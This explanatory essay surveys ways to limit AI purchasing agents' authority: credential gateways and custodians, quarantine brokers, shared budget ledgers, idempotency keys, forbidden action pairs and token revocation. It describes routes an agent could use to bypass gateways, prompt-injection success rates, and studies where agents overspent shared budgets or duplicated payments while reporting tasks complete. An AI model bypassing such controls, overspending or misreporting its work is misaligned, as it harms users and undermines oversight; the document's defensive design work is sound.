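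A supplier can combine the two approaches by using the token for fixed limits and the graph for facts that may change. Supplier A might let the price sub-agent read prices with only its token, but query the graph before accepting an order. It then needs a rule for when it can't reach the graph. If it relied on the token alone, an attacker whose grant had been withdrawn would have a reason to cut the connection. If it refused orders until the connection returned, the attacker could only read prices, but Ana's toner might arrive late.

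## Gateways and credential custodians for services that cannot check delegations

Many services cannot perform the ten-step check. They accept an API key, which is a long password for software, or an OAuth token with a broad scope, and anyone who presents one can do whatever it permits. Suppose Supplier B works this way, and Ana's office has one key that can place orders of any size, change the delivery address and download old invoices. If Ana gives the purchasing agent this key, her 400-euro limit exists only in the agent's instructions.

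A gateway between the agent and the supplier can check the delegation instead. It holds the real key and compares each order with the detailed grant. If the order fits, the gateway places it and returns only the result, so the agent never has the key.

### Wrapping a credential

Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, calls this credential wrapping. The agent receives a token that lists the permitted operations and contains a handle, a reference to the stored key that is useless anywhere else. When the agent sends a request, the gateway takes six steps:

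1. Check the token's signature and expiry.
2. Verify the agent's proof of possession.
3. Confirm that the token permits the operation.
4. Use the handle to fetch the real key from a vault.
5. Call the supplier with that key.
6. Return the supplier's response without the key.

Sweeney argues that a compromised agent then has no credential worth stealing. A thief who took both the token and the agent's signing key could still send orders through the gateway, but only within the token's limits and for at most an hour, the longest lifetime the draft allows.

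The usual practice is to hand the agent the real key, which *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls "authorization by exposure". An audit cited in the paper found exploitable credential leaks in 520 of 17,022 add-on skills for agents.

### The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol

The gateway in Sweeney's design can use the key at any time, so Ana has to trust it not to place orders she hasn't allowed. The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP), by Yu and colleagues, ties each use of the key to her approval. A custodian serves as the gateway and stores her keys in encrypted form. Unlocking them requires her passkey, a login credential that her phone or computer protects.

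Suppose the purchasing agent wants to order toner for 90 euros from Supplier B.

1. The agent writes the order as usual, with a reference in place of the key. Software outside the agent turns the order into a standard description, o:

```
action:    use Supplier B's key to order toner, 90 euros, office address
parties:   the custodian carries it out
validity:  until Friday 17:00, one use
```

2. The custodian generates a random number, r, that works once and expires within minutes. It sends r and the description to Ana's device.
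3. The device displays the description. If Ana approves, her passkey signs the value β:

```
β = H( label ‖ r ‖ H(o) )
```

Here H is a hash function, and the label marks the signature's purpose so that nobody can use the signature in another context. In the same step, the passkey produces a secret from which the device derives an unlocking key.

4. The device sends the custodian a grant, which consists of the description, r, the signature and the unlocking key. The agent cannot read this message, even if it relays it.
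5. The custodian marks r as used, checks the expiry, recomputes β from the description it received and verifies the signature. If somebody has changed 90 euros to 390 since Ana approved the order, β comes out differently and the check fails.
6. The unlocking key opens the encrypted store. The custodian takes out Supplier B's key, places the order and returns the result to the agent.

The device and the custodian must convert the description into exactly the same string of characters. If two different orders could produce the same string, Ana's signature on one would also be valid for the other.

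Ana can allow a grant to work once, several times or any number of times until it expires. Yu and colleagues recommend single-use grants for transactions and standing grants for repeated low-risk tasks, such as reading an inbox. Approving every order separately gives Ana the most control, but it brings back the stream of prompts that people learn to accept without reading.

### What the theorem proves and assumes

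The main theorem has two parts, both of which assume an attacker who controls the agent and the network. First, the custodian acts only under a fresh grant that Ana's passkey signed for that operation, and only within the grant's expiry and number of uses. Second, the agent never receives anything that would let it act again without the custodian, unless Ana approves exporting a key to it.

The proof assumes that the signatures, encryption and hash function are secure and that the channel from Ana's device is private. It also assumes that the custodian uses each random number only once, erases old keys, and keeps its record of open grants safe from tampering. Three further conditions concern the software around the protocol:

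| Condition | How it could fail at Supplier B |
|---|---|
| The description includes everything that affects what the order does | The order omits the address, so the supplier uses a default address that somebody has changed |
| Ana's device shows the description completely and accurately | The screen cuts off the delivery address |
| The agent cannot supply anything that matters after Ana approves | The order refers to a basket, and the agent adds paper to the basket before the custodian sends the order |

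These conditions depend on whether the people who set up the custodian understand how Supplier B's service works, so cryptography cannot guarantee them. Yu and colleagues say the guarantees also hold for standing grants, but a grant that lets the agent choose the goods later seems to break the third condition.

The theorem doesn't cover Ana's own mistakes, since the custodian will carry out a harmful order if she approves it. It also doesn't cover malicious code inside the custodian. The custodian decrypts the whole store to place even one order, so such code could then read all of Ana's keys. Yu and colleagues suggest running the custodian in protected hardware to reduce this risk.

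In their benchmark, a call through the custodian took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. They ran it on one machine with a simulated passkey, so the figures exclude network delay and the time a person takes to read and approve a request.

### Quarantining what an agent acquires

A custodian keeps its stored keys from the agent, but a supplier's response may contain a new one. Suppose the ordering sub-agent opens a free trade account at Supplier A to get a discount, and the response includes a key that can also buy on credit. The sub-agent now has more authority than Ana lent it, even though every step was permitted.

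Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, propose a broker that withholds new accounts, credentials and other resources until it has determined what they can do. They show that checking only the transaction records cannot always distinguish a safe resource from a dangerous one, because two purchases can have identical prices, scopes and receipts but deliver resources with different powers.

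The broker approves the proposed acquisition, sets aside any money needed and sends the request. It puts whatever comes back in a vault that the agent cannot reach. Then it queries the provider's systems to find out which permissions, network access and owner the resource has. If a detail is missing, the broker assumes the broadest power the resource could have. If it can't establish an upper limit, the resource stays in quarantine. Otherwise, the broker checks that the resource's powers fall within the grant before giving the agent a handle. Each use of the handle needs a single-use permit, which the broker checks again as the action takes effect.

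The comparison also includes everything the principal's agents already hold. For example, a rule can let them read confidential data or publish to the outside world, but not both. Budgets cannot replace such rules, because an agent can register several accounts without spending anything. A refund does not cancel the key, so the broker keeps counting the key until it has proof that nobody can use it.

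Zhu and Wang proved eight safety properties, assuming that every acquisition and every later use passes through the broker. They ran a reference version on 60 constructed cases involving paid services, API quotas, computing environments, credentials and new agents. It accepted all 20 harmless cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, and a separately written checker gave the same results. The checker also rejected all 89 deliberately altered records. Six simplified checks, each limited to information such as the price or the OAuth scope, accepted every unsafe case. Zhu and Wang built the cases to produce that result, so it illustrates their argument but does not measure how often real systems fail.

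In another test, components from two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, made 54 calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. All succeeded. Zhu and Wang fed 18 of these calls into a longer process that could start a container, an isolated environment for running software. Both legitimate runs finished, and none of the 16 unsafe runs started a container without authorisation.

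No language model chose the calls in these tests, and no outside provider took part. The results show that the software follows its rules in the cases tested, but not how well it would resist an attacker looking for a way around it. The design excludes general shell commands, direct network access and unregistered MCP servers. An agent with any of these could open the trade account itself and receive the key directly. The agent would also get the key if Supplier A emailed it to a mailbox the agent can read.

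Getting the necessary information from providers may be harder than enforcing the rules. Zhu and Wang searched 32 extracts from public protocols and an agent benchmark for the 39 pieces of information the broker needs, and 1,230 of the 1,248 possible entries were missing. The broker would therefore need a connector for each type of provider, and keys would stay in quarantine if their provider didn't reveal what they can do.

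### Inside the agent, on the network or in the operating system

| Place of the check | What it can examine | Routes around it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's program | Tool names, arguments and the conversation behind them | Other code in the program, a script the agent writes, a copied key |
| Network gateway | Destinations and, if it decrypts the traffic, requests | A direct connection, uninspected traffic, another account or login |
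| Operating system | Files, programs and network connections | A harmful request over a permitted connection, a flaw in the system itself |

A check inside the agent's program has the most context, so it could detect that an order for paper has nothing to do with a request for toner. But Yu and colleagues argue that everything a model's output can influence, including its memory and the software that runs its tools, should be treated as untrusted. They therefore require the custodian to be outside the untrusted part of the system.

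The operating system can stop the ordering sub-agent from opening a file that contains a key, even if the sub-agent writes a new program to open it. However, the operating system can't tell an encrypted order for 90 euros from one for 900. A gateway that decrypts the traffic can, but only if the operating system or the surrounding network forces all traffic through it.

NVIDIA's OpenShell, an open runtime for agents, combines a gateway with a credential custodian. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the Linux kernel restricts which files the agent can open and blocks system calls that could help it escape. A supervisor outside the agent's environment checks each outgoing connection by destination, port and the program that opened it. The agent has only a placeholder for each credential, which the supervisor replaces with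 the real one after the checks succeed.

An earlier guide, NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, describes a supervisor inside each sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent runs. In the newer design for Docker, the agent's container has no network connection and reaches the supervisor through a private channel, so a program that ignores the proxy settings still has no direct route out.

OpenShell denies outgoing connections by default, but several settings can weaken that protection:

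- If the operator adds a destination without specifying an inspected protocol, the supervisor applies no rules to the requests sent there.
- When the operator does write request rules, the default mode is "audit", which records violations but forwards the requests anyway. NVIDIA recommends starting this way and switching to enforcement once the rules prove correct.
- The setting `tls: skip` passes encrypted traffic through unread. It also prevents the supervisor from inserting credentials.
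- Any permitted destination can become a route for leaking data, because an agent can include confidential text in an allowed request.

Even with enforcement on, OpenShell's rules for ordinary web interfaces match the request's method and path. They can let the price sub-agent read from an interface while blocking writes to it. But a rule that lets the ordering sub-agent send orders to Supplier B allows an order for 900 euros as well as one for 90. OpenShell would keep the supplier's key away from the agent, but enforcing Ana's spending limit would need a further check.

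### What a gateway costs

A gateway that serves a whole office may hold the keys to its supplier accounts, mailboxes and bank accounts. Without a gateway, those keys would be spread among agents that anyone might manipulate with a sentence on a web page. A gateway should be harder to take over because it runs conventional code that does not follow instructions in text, but a successful break-in could expose all the keys at once.

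Several designs limit that loss. SUDP encrypts the keys so that a thief who copies the custodian's disk cannot read them without a passkey. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) separates the component that decides on a request from the one that delivers credentials, which could prevent a fault in one from compromising both. Offices can also give the gateway the narrowest keys each service offers and run separate gateways for purchasing and banking.

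If the gateway stops working, all the agents that depend on it stop too. An office may keep a spare copy of Supplier B's key for emergencies, but an agent that finds the copy can bypass every check. Keeping the spare where only people can reach it prevents this, though someone then has to place urgent orders by hand during an outage.

A gateway can also be wrong about what a request will do. If the purchasing agent sends "buy basket 7311", the gateway can't get the total without querying Supplier B, and the basket may change before the order arrives. NVIDIA warns of a similar problem with GraphQL, a query language for web services, in which a client may send only the hash of a stored query. The hash doesn't show whether the query reads or deletes data, so NVIDIA recommends refusing such requests unless the operator keeps a trusted list of what each hash means.

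OpenShell's policy prover has the same limitation. It uses formal logic either to prove that a set of permissions stays within the operator's boundary or to find an action that exceeds it. NVIDIA says it checks "modeled permissions", so the proof does not cover any effect of Supplier B's interface that the model omits.

Using the office's ordinary key also brings back impersonation, because Supplier B cannot tell an agent's orders from Ana's. Only the gateway's log shows which agent acted and under whose grant. In a dispute, the supplier has to rely on a record kept by its customer.

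### When a gateway counts as resource enforcement

A gateway can provide the same protection as a check at the supplier if the agent has no other way to reach the account. The gateway must hold the only credential available to the agent's side, and Supplier B must refuse requests without a valid credential. The gateway must also send exactly the order it checked, and the order must contain everything that determines its effect. An order outside Ana's grant then never reaches the supplier's ordering service.

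The agent can bypass the gateway if it finds a forgotten copy of the key or can control a browser in which Ana is still logged in to Supplier B. If it can read her email, it might also reset the account's password and create a new key. In each case, the supplier accepts an order that never passed through the gateway, even though the gateway works correctly.

A gateway that controls access to the key but cannot interpret the order gives only partial protection. For example, it can stop the agent from using the invoice or payment functions, but not from overspending. Ana could reduce the remaining risk by asking Supplier B to set a spending cap on the account itself, which would apply even if someone stole the key.

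A gateway run by Supplier B would come closest to true resource enforcement, because the supplier knows its prices and default addresses and can close the other routes into its ordering service. Yu and colleagues list the service itself as one possible custodian, provided it cooperates. Sweeney expects some services to accept delegated tokens directly in future. The gateway would then exchange the agent's token for one limited to the permitted operations, and the agent would present the new token directly to the supplier.

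## Valid requests that add up to an unauthorised result

Ana's agents can exceed what she allowed even if a supplier or gateway checks every order correctly. Suppose the purchasing agent starts three ordering sub-agents and gives each a token for up to 150 euros. Each limit is lower than the purchasing agent's own limit of 400 euros, so every token passes the narrowing check. If all three sub-agents spend the full amount, Ana pays 450 euros.

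Actions that are harmless separately can also do harm together, as when an agent reads private records and then emails an outsider. An agent can also use a permission exactly as written, but for a purpose somebody else chose. The credentials are valid in all these cases, so checking them more carefully does not help.

### Keeping one total

Showing agents a running total does not reliably keep them within a shared budget. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave a team of three agents 20 command runs to share. The team exceeded this budget in all five trials, using about three times as many runs as allowed. When Heng showed the agents the live count, they still exceeded the budget in four of five trials. When the surrounding software kept the count and refused the 21st run, no team exceeded the budget, and average progress on the task did not fall. Each condition had only five trials, but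 the problem also occurs outside tests. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents exceeded their budgets.

Software outside the agents should therefore keep the count, and it has to check the balance and set the money aside in one indivisible step. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two 4,000-dollar payments that arrive together when 5,000 dollars remain. The software will approve both if it reads the balance for each before deducting either, but it will reject the second if it finishes checking and deducting the first before starting on the second.

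Their design, from the identity company ChainIT, would handle an order from one of Ana's sub-agents in five steps:

1. The agent writes the order in a standard form that includes the amount and the recipient. A hash of this form identifies the exact order.
2. A ledger checks that enough money remains and reserves the amount, with no other request in between.
3. A gateway issues a credential that works once, only for this order, and expires within minutes.
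4. The component that submits the payment recomputes the hash from the instruction it is about to send. If the two hashes match, it uses up the credential and submits the payment.
5. The ledger records the outcome.

Blackburn and colleagues describe this design but report no measurements of it. Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines the balance for a similar scheme:

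```
remaining = total − consumed − reserved
```

With a ledger of this kind, Ana's three sub-agents could not spend 450 euros:

| Event | Reserved | Consumed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana grants 400 euros | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| First sub-agent requests 150 | 150 | 0 | 250 |
| Second sub-agent requests 150 | 300 | 0 | 100 |
| Third sub-agent requests 150: refused | 300 | 0 | 100 |
| Supplier A confirms the first order | 150 | 150 | 100 |
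| Third sub-agent requests 100 | 250 | 150 | 0 |

Ana's two suppliers are separate businesses. If each kept its own ledger, her agents could spend 400 euros at each. Schrock therefore requires everyone who can spend or pass on part of a budget to use one shared store. In Ana's case, the authorization server could run the store, and both suppliers would have to contact it before accepting an order.

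The purchasing agent can also divide the money in advance. In Schrock's draft, creating an allowance for a sub-agent deducts it from the parent's balance. After giving away 150 euros twice, the purchasing agent has 100 left and cannot create a third allowance of 150. *Concordat* (2026), a programming framework for agents, splits budgets the same way. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent that "gave" a sub-agent minus 100 dollars gained 100. The developers fixed this in the next version.

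Dividing the money lets each agent keep working when it cannot reach the shared ledger. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show that an undivided budget cannot provide this benefit. When a network failure separates two agents, neither can tell whether the other has spent the last shared euro. At least one has to stop spending, or they risk spending it twice. Ana could set aside 200 euros for each supplier, and both could then accept orders during the failure. But Supplier A would refuse an order for 250 euros even if nobody had spent anything.

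### When nobody knows whether an order went through

A lost reply can lead workers to exceed a budget even when it was divided correctly. Zhu and Wang describe two workers, each allowed to make one payment. The first worker sends its payment, but the reply never arrives. Its controller assumes that the worker has failed and returns the allowance, which it believes is unused, to the parent, which gives it to the second worker. The second worker makes two payments and the first worker's payment then completes, so three payments are made under a grant for two.

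Their remedy is to keep the money out of reach until somebody knows what happened. Every unit of the budget is always in one of six states:

```
issued = available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited
```

Money is quarantined while the outcome of its request is unknown. It becomes available again only if the service proves that the payment did not happen and can no longer happen, so a timeout is not enough. Schrock's draft is equally strict and charges the budget whenever an action may have taken effect. As a result, a supplier that never answers can lock up part of Ana's 400 euros until Friday.

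Zhu and Wang tested their rules with a model checker and by crashing programs that shared a database, but not with a live payment provider. Schrock's tests come from the team that wrote the software, and the prototype lacks several fields that the draft requires.

A ledger can keep total spending within a limit, but it does not stop an agent from making the same payment twice. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment went through, but the service returned an error. In one run, the agent checked its past payments, found that one and went on to the next coworker. In another, it paid the same coworker again, which emptied the account, and it charged the last coworker's payment to the user's card.

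The usual protection against duplicate actions is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same whenever a client repeats a request. If a service has already carried out a request with that key, it returns the earlier result instead of acting again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how much this matters in 25,930 simulated episodes with nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

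The six strongest models repeated an action in 0.5 percent of episodes when it had succeeded and only the reply was missing, because they checked first. They repeated it in 56 percent when the original request was still on its way, because the check found nothing, and then both requests arrived. Better reasoning cannot solve this, because the agent cannot tell a late request from one that will never arrive. Li proves that checking alone is enough only if there is a known limit on how late a request can be. Across the faults tested, letting every action carry a key cut duplicates from 28 to 4 percent. In 90 percent of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent had reported that the task was complete.

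The duplicates that remained under late requests came from agents that sent no key the first time or changed it for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1". Retries with the original key caused no duplicates. The wording of a tool description can also affect which key an agent chooses. In *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the researchers called an extra key an "Alternative key string", but in 10 of 40 when they called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two related models chose correctly every time. Software outside the model can avoid the problem by attaching the key.

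### When the agent changes its plan

Duplicate detection assumes that a retry is the same request. An agent may react to a timeout by trying something else, and Zhou and Zhang point out that it can change the arguments, split the request or switch tools. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes keys in a way that makes the difficulty visible:

```
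k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)
```

Any change to the payload, which is the content of the request, produces a new key. Suppose the ordering sub-agent orders toner for 90 euros from Supplier A, gets no reply, and orders the same toner from Supplier B. Supplier B has no record of the first order, so it cannot recognise the second as a repeat. If both orders go through, Ana has spent 180 euros on two cartridges when she needed one, and the total is still within her limit.

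A fresh token can cause the same failure at a single supplier. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who confirms one $500 transfer. The transfer succeeds, but the reply is lost, and the agent asks for permission again. The server issues a second single-use token, and the user pays twice even though the agent used each token only once.

CapLease ties the limit to the user's confirmation instead of the token. It keeps a permanent record containing the confirmation, a standard description of the action and the number of times the action may happen. If the agent asks again in different words, the system has to recognise the same action and return the existing record. The order at Supplier B would be a different action, so Ana would have to confirm it. In 10,152 test runs, uncertain outcomes often led agents to repeat equivalent calls. An ordinary server ledger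 with the same records protected users equally well, so the protection comes from keeping the record and not from the token's format.

CapLease suits purchases that Ana confirms individually. Under a standing grant, the agent can choose a new order without asking her, so the grant needs a limit on quantity as well as money. If Ana allows one toner cartridge across both suppliers, the first order reserves that allowance, and Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping the reservation while the outcome is unknown. The order at Supplier B would then fail. For this to work, the ledger must record that the two suppliers' product codes both refer to a toner cartridge.

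Someone still has to find out what happened to the first order. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested a system with its recovery step switched off and found that the system still suppressed duplicates but left uncertain outcomes unresolved. A supplier therefore needs to offer a way to look up an order as well as to repeat it safely.

### Actions that are safe only separately

Suppose the purchasing agent may read the office mailbox, to see what people have asked for, and may write to suppliers with questions. A dishonest supplier could use its page to ask the agent for recent correspondence "to prepare a quote". The grant allows the agent to read the mailbox and to write to the supplier, but Ana would not want it to send the office's correspondence to the supplier.

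The scopes in *Bounded Agents* include a list of prohibited combinations for such cases. A gateway outside the model assigns every tool to an action type and records which types the agents have used in the session. Before allowing an action, it checks whether that action would complete a prohibited pair. If the list pairs "read private data" with "send to an outsider", the gateway refuses to send mail to outsiders after an agent has opened the mailbox. The history covers the whole delegation chain, so the check still applies when one sub-agent reads and another sends.

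A rule that forbids a pair of actions can miss a longer sequence that leads to the same result. For example, an agent could read a private record, copy it into a new file and send that file through an internal channel that is normally harmless to use. The gateway therefore also accepts lists of longer forbidden sequences and refuses any action that would complete one.

The paper's main theorem is that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome if, for each such outcome, the list contains a pair of action types that the outcome requires. An agent would have to perform both actions in that pair, but the gateway would refuse the second because the first would already be in the history.

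This argument needs a complete list that stays fixed during the session and a gateway that makes decisions one at a time. If one sub-agent asks to read the mailbox at the same moment as another asks to write to a supplier, two parallel checks may each find an empty history and allow its request. The same gap lets through the two payments in Blackburn and colleagues' example. To close it, the gateway must record each decision before it makes the next.

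A second theorem covers the damage that an agent could do after a hand-over. The operator gives each resource r a damage score between 0 and 1, and the agents share a limit on the total:

```
reach = permitted resources ∩ { r : damage(r) ≤ limit − damage already counted }
```

A sub-agent has no more permitted resources than its parent and no higher limit, and it inherits the damage already counted. Its reach therefore cannot exceed its parent's, but it may be the same, so the theorem does not guarantee that delegation makes an agent safer.

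*Bounded Agents* reports tests on two public sets of attacks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. The AgentDojo tests inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results do not depend on whether the attack would have led a model to make that call.

| Attack | Success without the checks | Success with them |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, stealing data, one pair missing from the list | 100% | 39.9% |
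| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo, sending data out | 75–100%, depending on the area | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The zeros show that a suitable list works, but the same researcher designed the checks and wrote the lists, so these tests don't show whether an office would write a suitable one. When one pair was missing from the list, about two fifths of the thefts got through. Direct harm often takes only a single permitted action, which no list of combinations can catch. The lower figures for destruction and manipulation come mainly from a different check, which compares each action with the task declared at the start.

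The checks also blocked useful work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of completed tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused them all. One reason to expect such losses is that the pair check ignores what a message contains. Once the purchasing agent has opened the mailbox, for example, it cannot ask a supplier whether a cartridge fits the printer. Ana could declare in advance that the job requires both actions, but that would remove the pair from the list, and the check would no longer protect against it.

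The history also ends with the session, so an agent that reads the mailbox on Tuesday and writes to the supplier in a new session on Wednesday passes the check. Bucci and colleagues warn that an agent can also combine several people's grants to do something that none of them allowed. If the purchasing agent also worked for Ana's colleague Ben, it could read his customer list under his grant and write to a supplier under Ana's. Preventing this requires a check that covers every grant the agent holds.

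### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an early case of misdirected authority. A compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records. The compiler had permission from two sources, and nothing in the request showed which one it was using.

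A purchasing agent is in a similar position, because it holds Ana's permission to order and reads pages that other people write. Hardy's compiler could go wrong only through an input that it treated as a file name, whereas a language model may act on any sentence it reads. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in those pages, which security engineers call prompt injection. *Bounded Agents* cites a public contest, the Gray Swan IPI Arena, in which attacks succeeded against all 13 leading models tested, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent depending on the model. Even the lowest rate is a problem when an attacker can try thousands of times.

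Hardy's solution tied permission to a named object. A user would give the compiler the output file's name together with permission for that file, and only someone who already had permission for the billing file could give the compiler that permission. Ana's grant can work the same way if it fixes the delivery address. Text on a web page may persuade the agent to request another address, but it cannot provide the permission the supplier requires.

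This helps much less with choices that the grant leaves to the agent. Ana wants the agent to compare products, so a dishonest page can steer it towards expensive paper from an approved supplier. Naming the recipient of a message also does not control what the message contains.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish influence from authority. Suppose, in their example, that an agent may send a report to a company's partner contact. A trusted directory that lists Alice as the contact settles a choice within the grant. If a document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, following it would widen the grant, which the document has no authority to do. Restricting a source to short answers does not solve the problem. If a workflow accepts only yes or no to the question "Is this draft approved for external release?", a single word can release confidential data, so the software has to check who is entitled to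 answer.

A person can give a source this kind of role in advance. Ana could tell the agent to buy whatever is on the office manager's restocking list, up to 400 euros. The list would then legitimately determine what the agent buys, but a line in it raising the limit to 600 euros would have no effect.

### Tracking where information comes from

Information-flow control enforces such roles by attaching labels to data and keeping them attached as the agent works. Some labels record who may see the data, and others how far to trust its source. Zhou and Zhang describe two systems that do this. CaMeL separates planning from the processing of outside data, tracks which values depend on which, and checks them when the agent calls a tool. Fides carries confidentiality and trust labels through each step of the agent's work.

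In Ana's case, an address copied from a supplier's page would carry an "untrusted" label, and a rule could forbid untrusted values in the delivery field. Text from the mailbox would carry a "private" label and could not go into a message to a supplier. The agent could still send a question about the printer that used no mailbox text, so this approach is less restrictive than banning every outside message after the agent has read private data.

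The labels have to be accurate and stay attached when an agent summarises a document or passes it to another agent. If a model reads private and public text together, a cautious system may have to treat everything the model writes afterwards as private. Useful work also requires exceptions. For example, a price from an untrusted page has to influence the purchase, so a rule must allow it to. A supplier that exaggerates the quality of its paper can then win the order, even if every label is correct.

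### Approval by a person

A person can often spot a purchase that is permitted but pointless. Ana might notice that the office doesn't need 300 euros' worth of paper. *Bounded Agents* reserves this remedy for actions that matter. It calculates a score from how hard an action is to reverse, how much it could affect and how sensitive the data is:

```
impact = w₁ · irreversibility + w₂ · extent + w₃ · sensitivity
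```

The operator chooses the weights and a threshold above which the gateway requires a single-use approval for that exact action. Blackburn and colleagues add that this approval should not widen the standing grant. If Ana approves one order for 450 euros, the agent's next order is still subject to the old limit. They also require the approver to have the right to authorise the purchase independently, since approval from somebody without that right adds no authority.

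South warned that people who receive too many requests stop reading them. Bucci and colleagues argue that systems cause this by asking about every action in the same way, whatever its consequences, though they do not measure the effect. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one harmful request among many routine ones.

Zhou and Zhang suggest asking for approval less often and more clearly. One approval can cover several tool calls that carry out the same decision, and it can stay valid while its conditions hold. The request should explain what extra access it would allow and whether a less intrusive option exists. For Ana, this could mean one question about a complete basket, and another only if the agent requests a new address or more money. With fewer questions, more depends on the automatic limits, so they must be tight enough for her to accept the worst purchase they allow. Approval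 also depends on what she knows, and a convincing false invoice can deceive her as well as the agent. Pausing for her answer may not stop work already under way.

### Whether the principal still stands behind the action

Approval, and the authority behind a standing grant, both assume that Ana is able to decide. The five values of the "subject agency state" that Bucci and colleagues propose would each have a different effect on her agent:

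| State of the person | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|
| Normal | Follows current instructions and can receive new authority |
| Temporarily unavailable | Continues under earlier instructions |
| Impaired | Takes only actions the person approved in advance for this state, and holds new instructions |
| Unresponsive | Comes under the authority of somebody the person chose earlier |
| Permanently incapacitated | Acts under a legal arrangement such as a power of attorney, guided by the person's earlier wishes |

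The third row departs most from current practice. An ordinary system accepts any instruction from someone who logs in correctly, even if that person is confused after an accident. Bucci and colleagues would consider the state of everyone in a delegation chain, including both a director and the manager who passed on the director's authority.

The proposal is easiest to defend for agents that act for years, such as one that pays an elderly person's bills. But software that assesses people by their responsiveness and habits would have to monitor them closely, and it could still misclassify a holiday as an illness. A false finding of impairment would take away someone's control of their own affairs, which gives a dishonest relative a reason to provoke one. Ana's grant ends on Friday, so a colleague with the power to cancel it would protect her with far fewer drawbacks.

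A person can also be well but no longer want the action. Bucci and colleagues use the term "ghost execution" for an agent that keeps working with valid credentials after its purpose has ended. If Ben has already bought the toner, Ana's agent can still place an order that passes every check, because no supplier's records show that the office doesn't need more.

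## Withdrawing credentials in real time

At 10:00 on Wednesday, Ana learns that a colleague has already bought the toner, and she cancels the purchasing agent's grant. The authorization server records the change immediately. A minute later the agent sends an order to Supplier A, which checks the token using a stored copy of the server's public key. The signature is still valid and the token doesn't expire until Friday at 17:00, so the supplier accepts the order.

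A signature proves what the authorization server decided when it signed the token. Ana can't change the copy that the agent holds, and a supplier that never contacts the server can't find out that she has changed her mind. To end the agent's access before Friday, either someone has to tell the supplier or the token has to stop working on its own. Engineers use seven methods, often in combination.

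| Method | Who learns of the withdrawal | Delay | Main cost | If the network fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | The authorization server, which refuses to renew | The rest of the token's life | Frequent renewals | Tokens expire and honest work stops |
| OAuth revocation | The authorization server | None there, but suppliers need another method | One request | The request never arrives and the token still works |
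| Query on each use | The supplier, when it asks | Almost none | A query for every call | The supplier gets no answer |
| Published status list | Every supplier that downloads the list | Until the next download | Small, because many tokens share a list | The supplier uses its old copy until that expires |
| Pushed event | Every supplier that subscribes | The delivery time | A connection between each pair of organisations | The supplier hears nothing and may assume all is well |
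| Epoch | Whoever receives the new number | Depends on how the number travels | One stored number per grant | The supplier keeps accepting the old number |
| Lease | Whoever would have renewed it | The rest of the lease | Regular renewals | The lease lapses and honest work stops |

### Short expiry and OAuth revocation

Short expiry requires no message to the supplier. The authorization server issues access tokens that last a few minutes and stops issuing them after Ana's withdrawal. Sweeney recommends 15 minutes for agents. The server must stop issuing tokens because an agent with a working refresh token could otherwise keep getting new ones until Friday.

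Bucci and colleagues argue that an expiry date cannot replace revocation. The expiry date limits how long a service has to keep track of a withdrawn grant, but a grant should end when the reason for it ends, and nobody issuing the token can predict when that will be.

RFC 7009, published in 2013, defines a standard way to cancel an OAuth token. The client, here the purchasing agent's own software, sends the token to the authorization server, which marks it as invalid. If it is a refresh token, the server should also cancel the access tokens issued under the same grant, if it supports doing so. This suits an agent that has finished its job, but Ana cannot rely on a compromised agent to cancel its own token, so she also needs a way to cancel it at the authorization server.

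In either case, the cancellation changes only the server's records. It does not cover credentials derived from the token, permissions that services have cached, or work that a service has already accepted (Zhu and Wang, 2026, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*).

### Asking the issuer, or reading a published list

Under RFC 7662, a 2015 standard called token introspection, the supplier sends each token it receives to the authorization server to check whether the token is still active. The server checks the records that Ana changed, so the agent's order at 10:01 fails. However, every request to the supplier must now wait for this check, and whoever runs the authorization server can see when and where Ana's agents use their tokens.

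A status list avoids both problems by publishing the status of many tokens at once. Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), in *Token Status List (TSL)*, define the format. When the authorization server issues a token, it assigns the token a position in a long row of bits and writes that position, with the list's address, into the token. A short list might look like this:

```
position:   0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7
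status:     0  0  0  1  0  0  0  0
```

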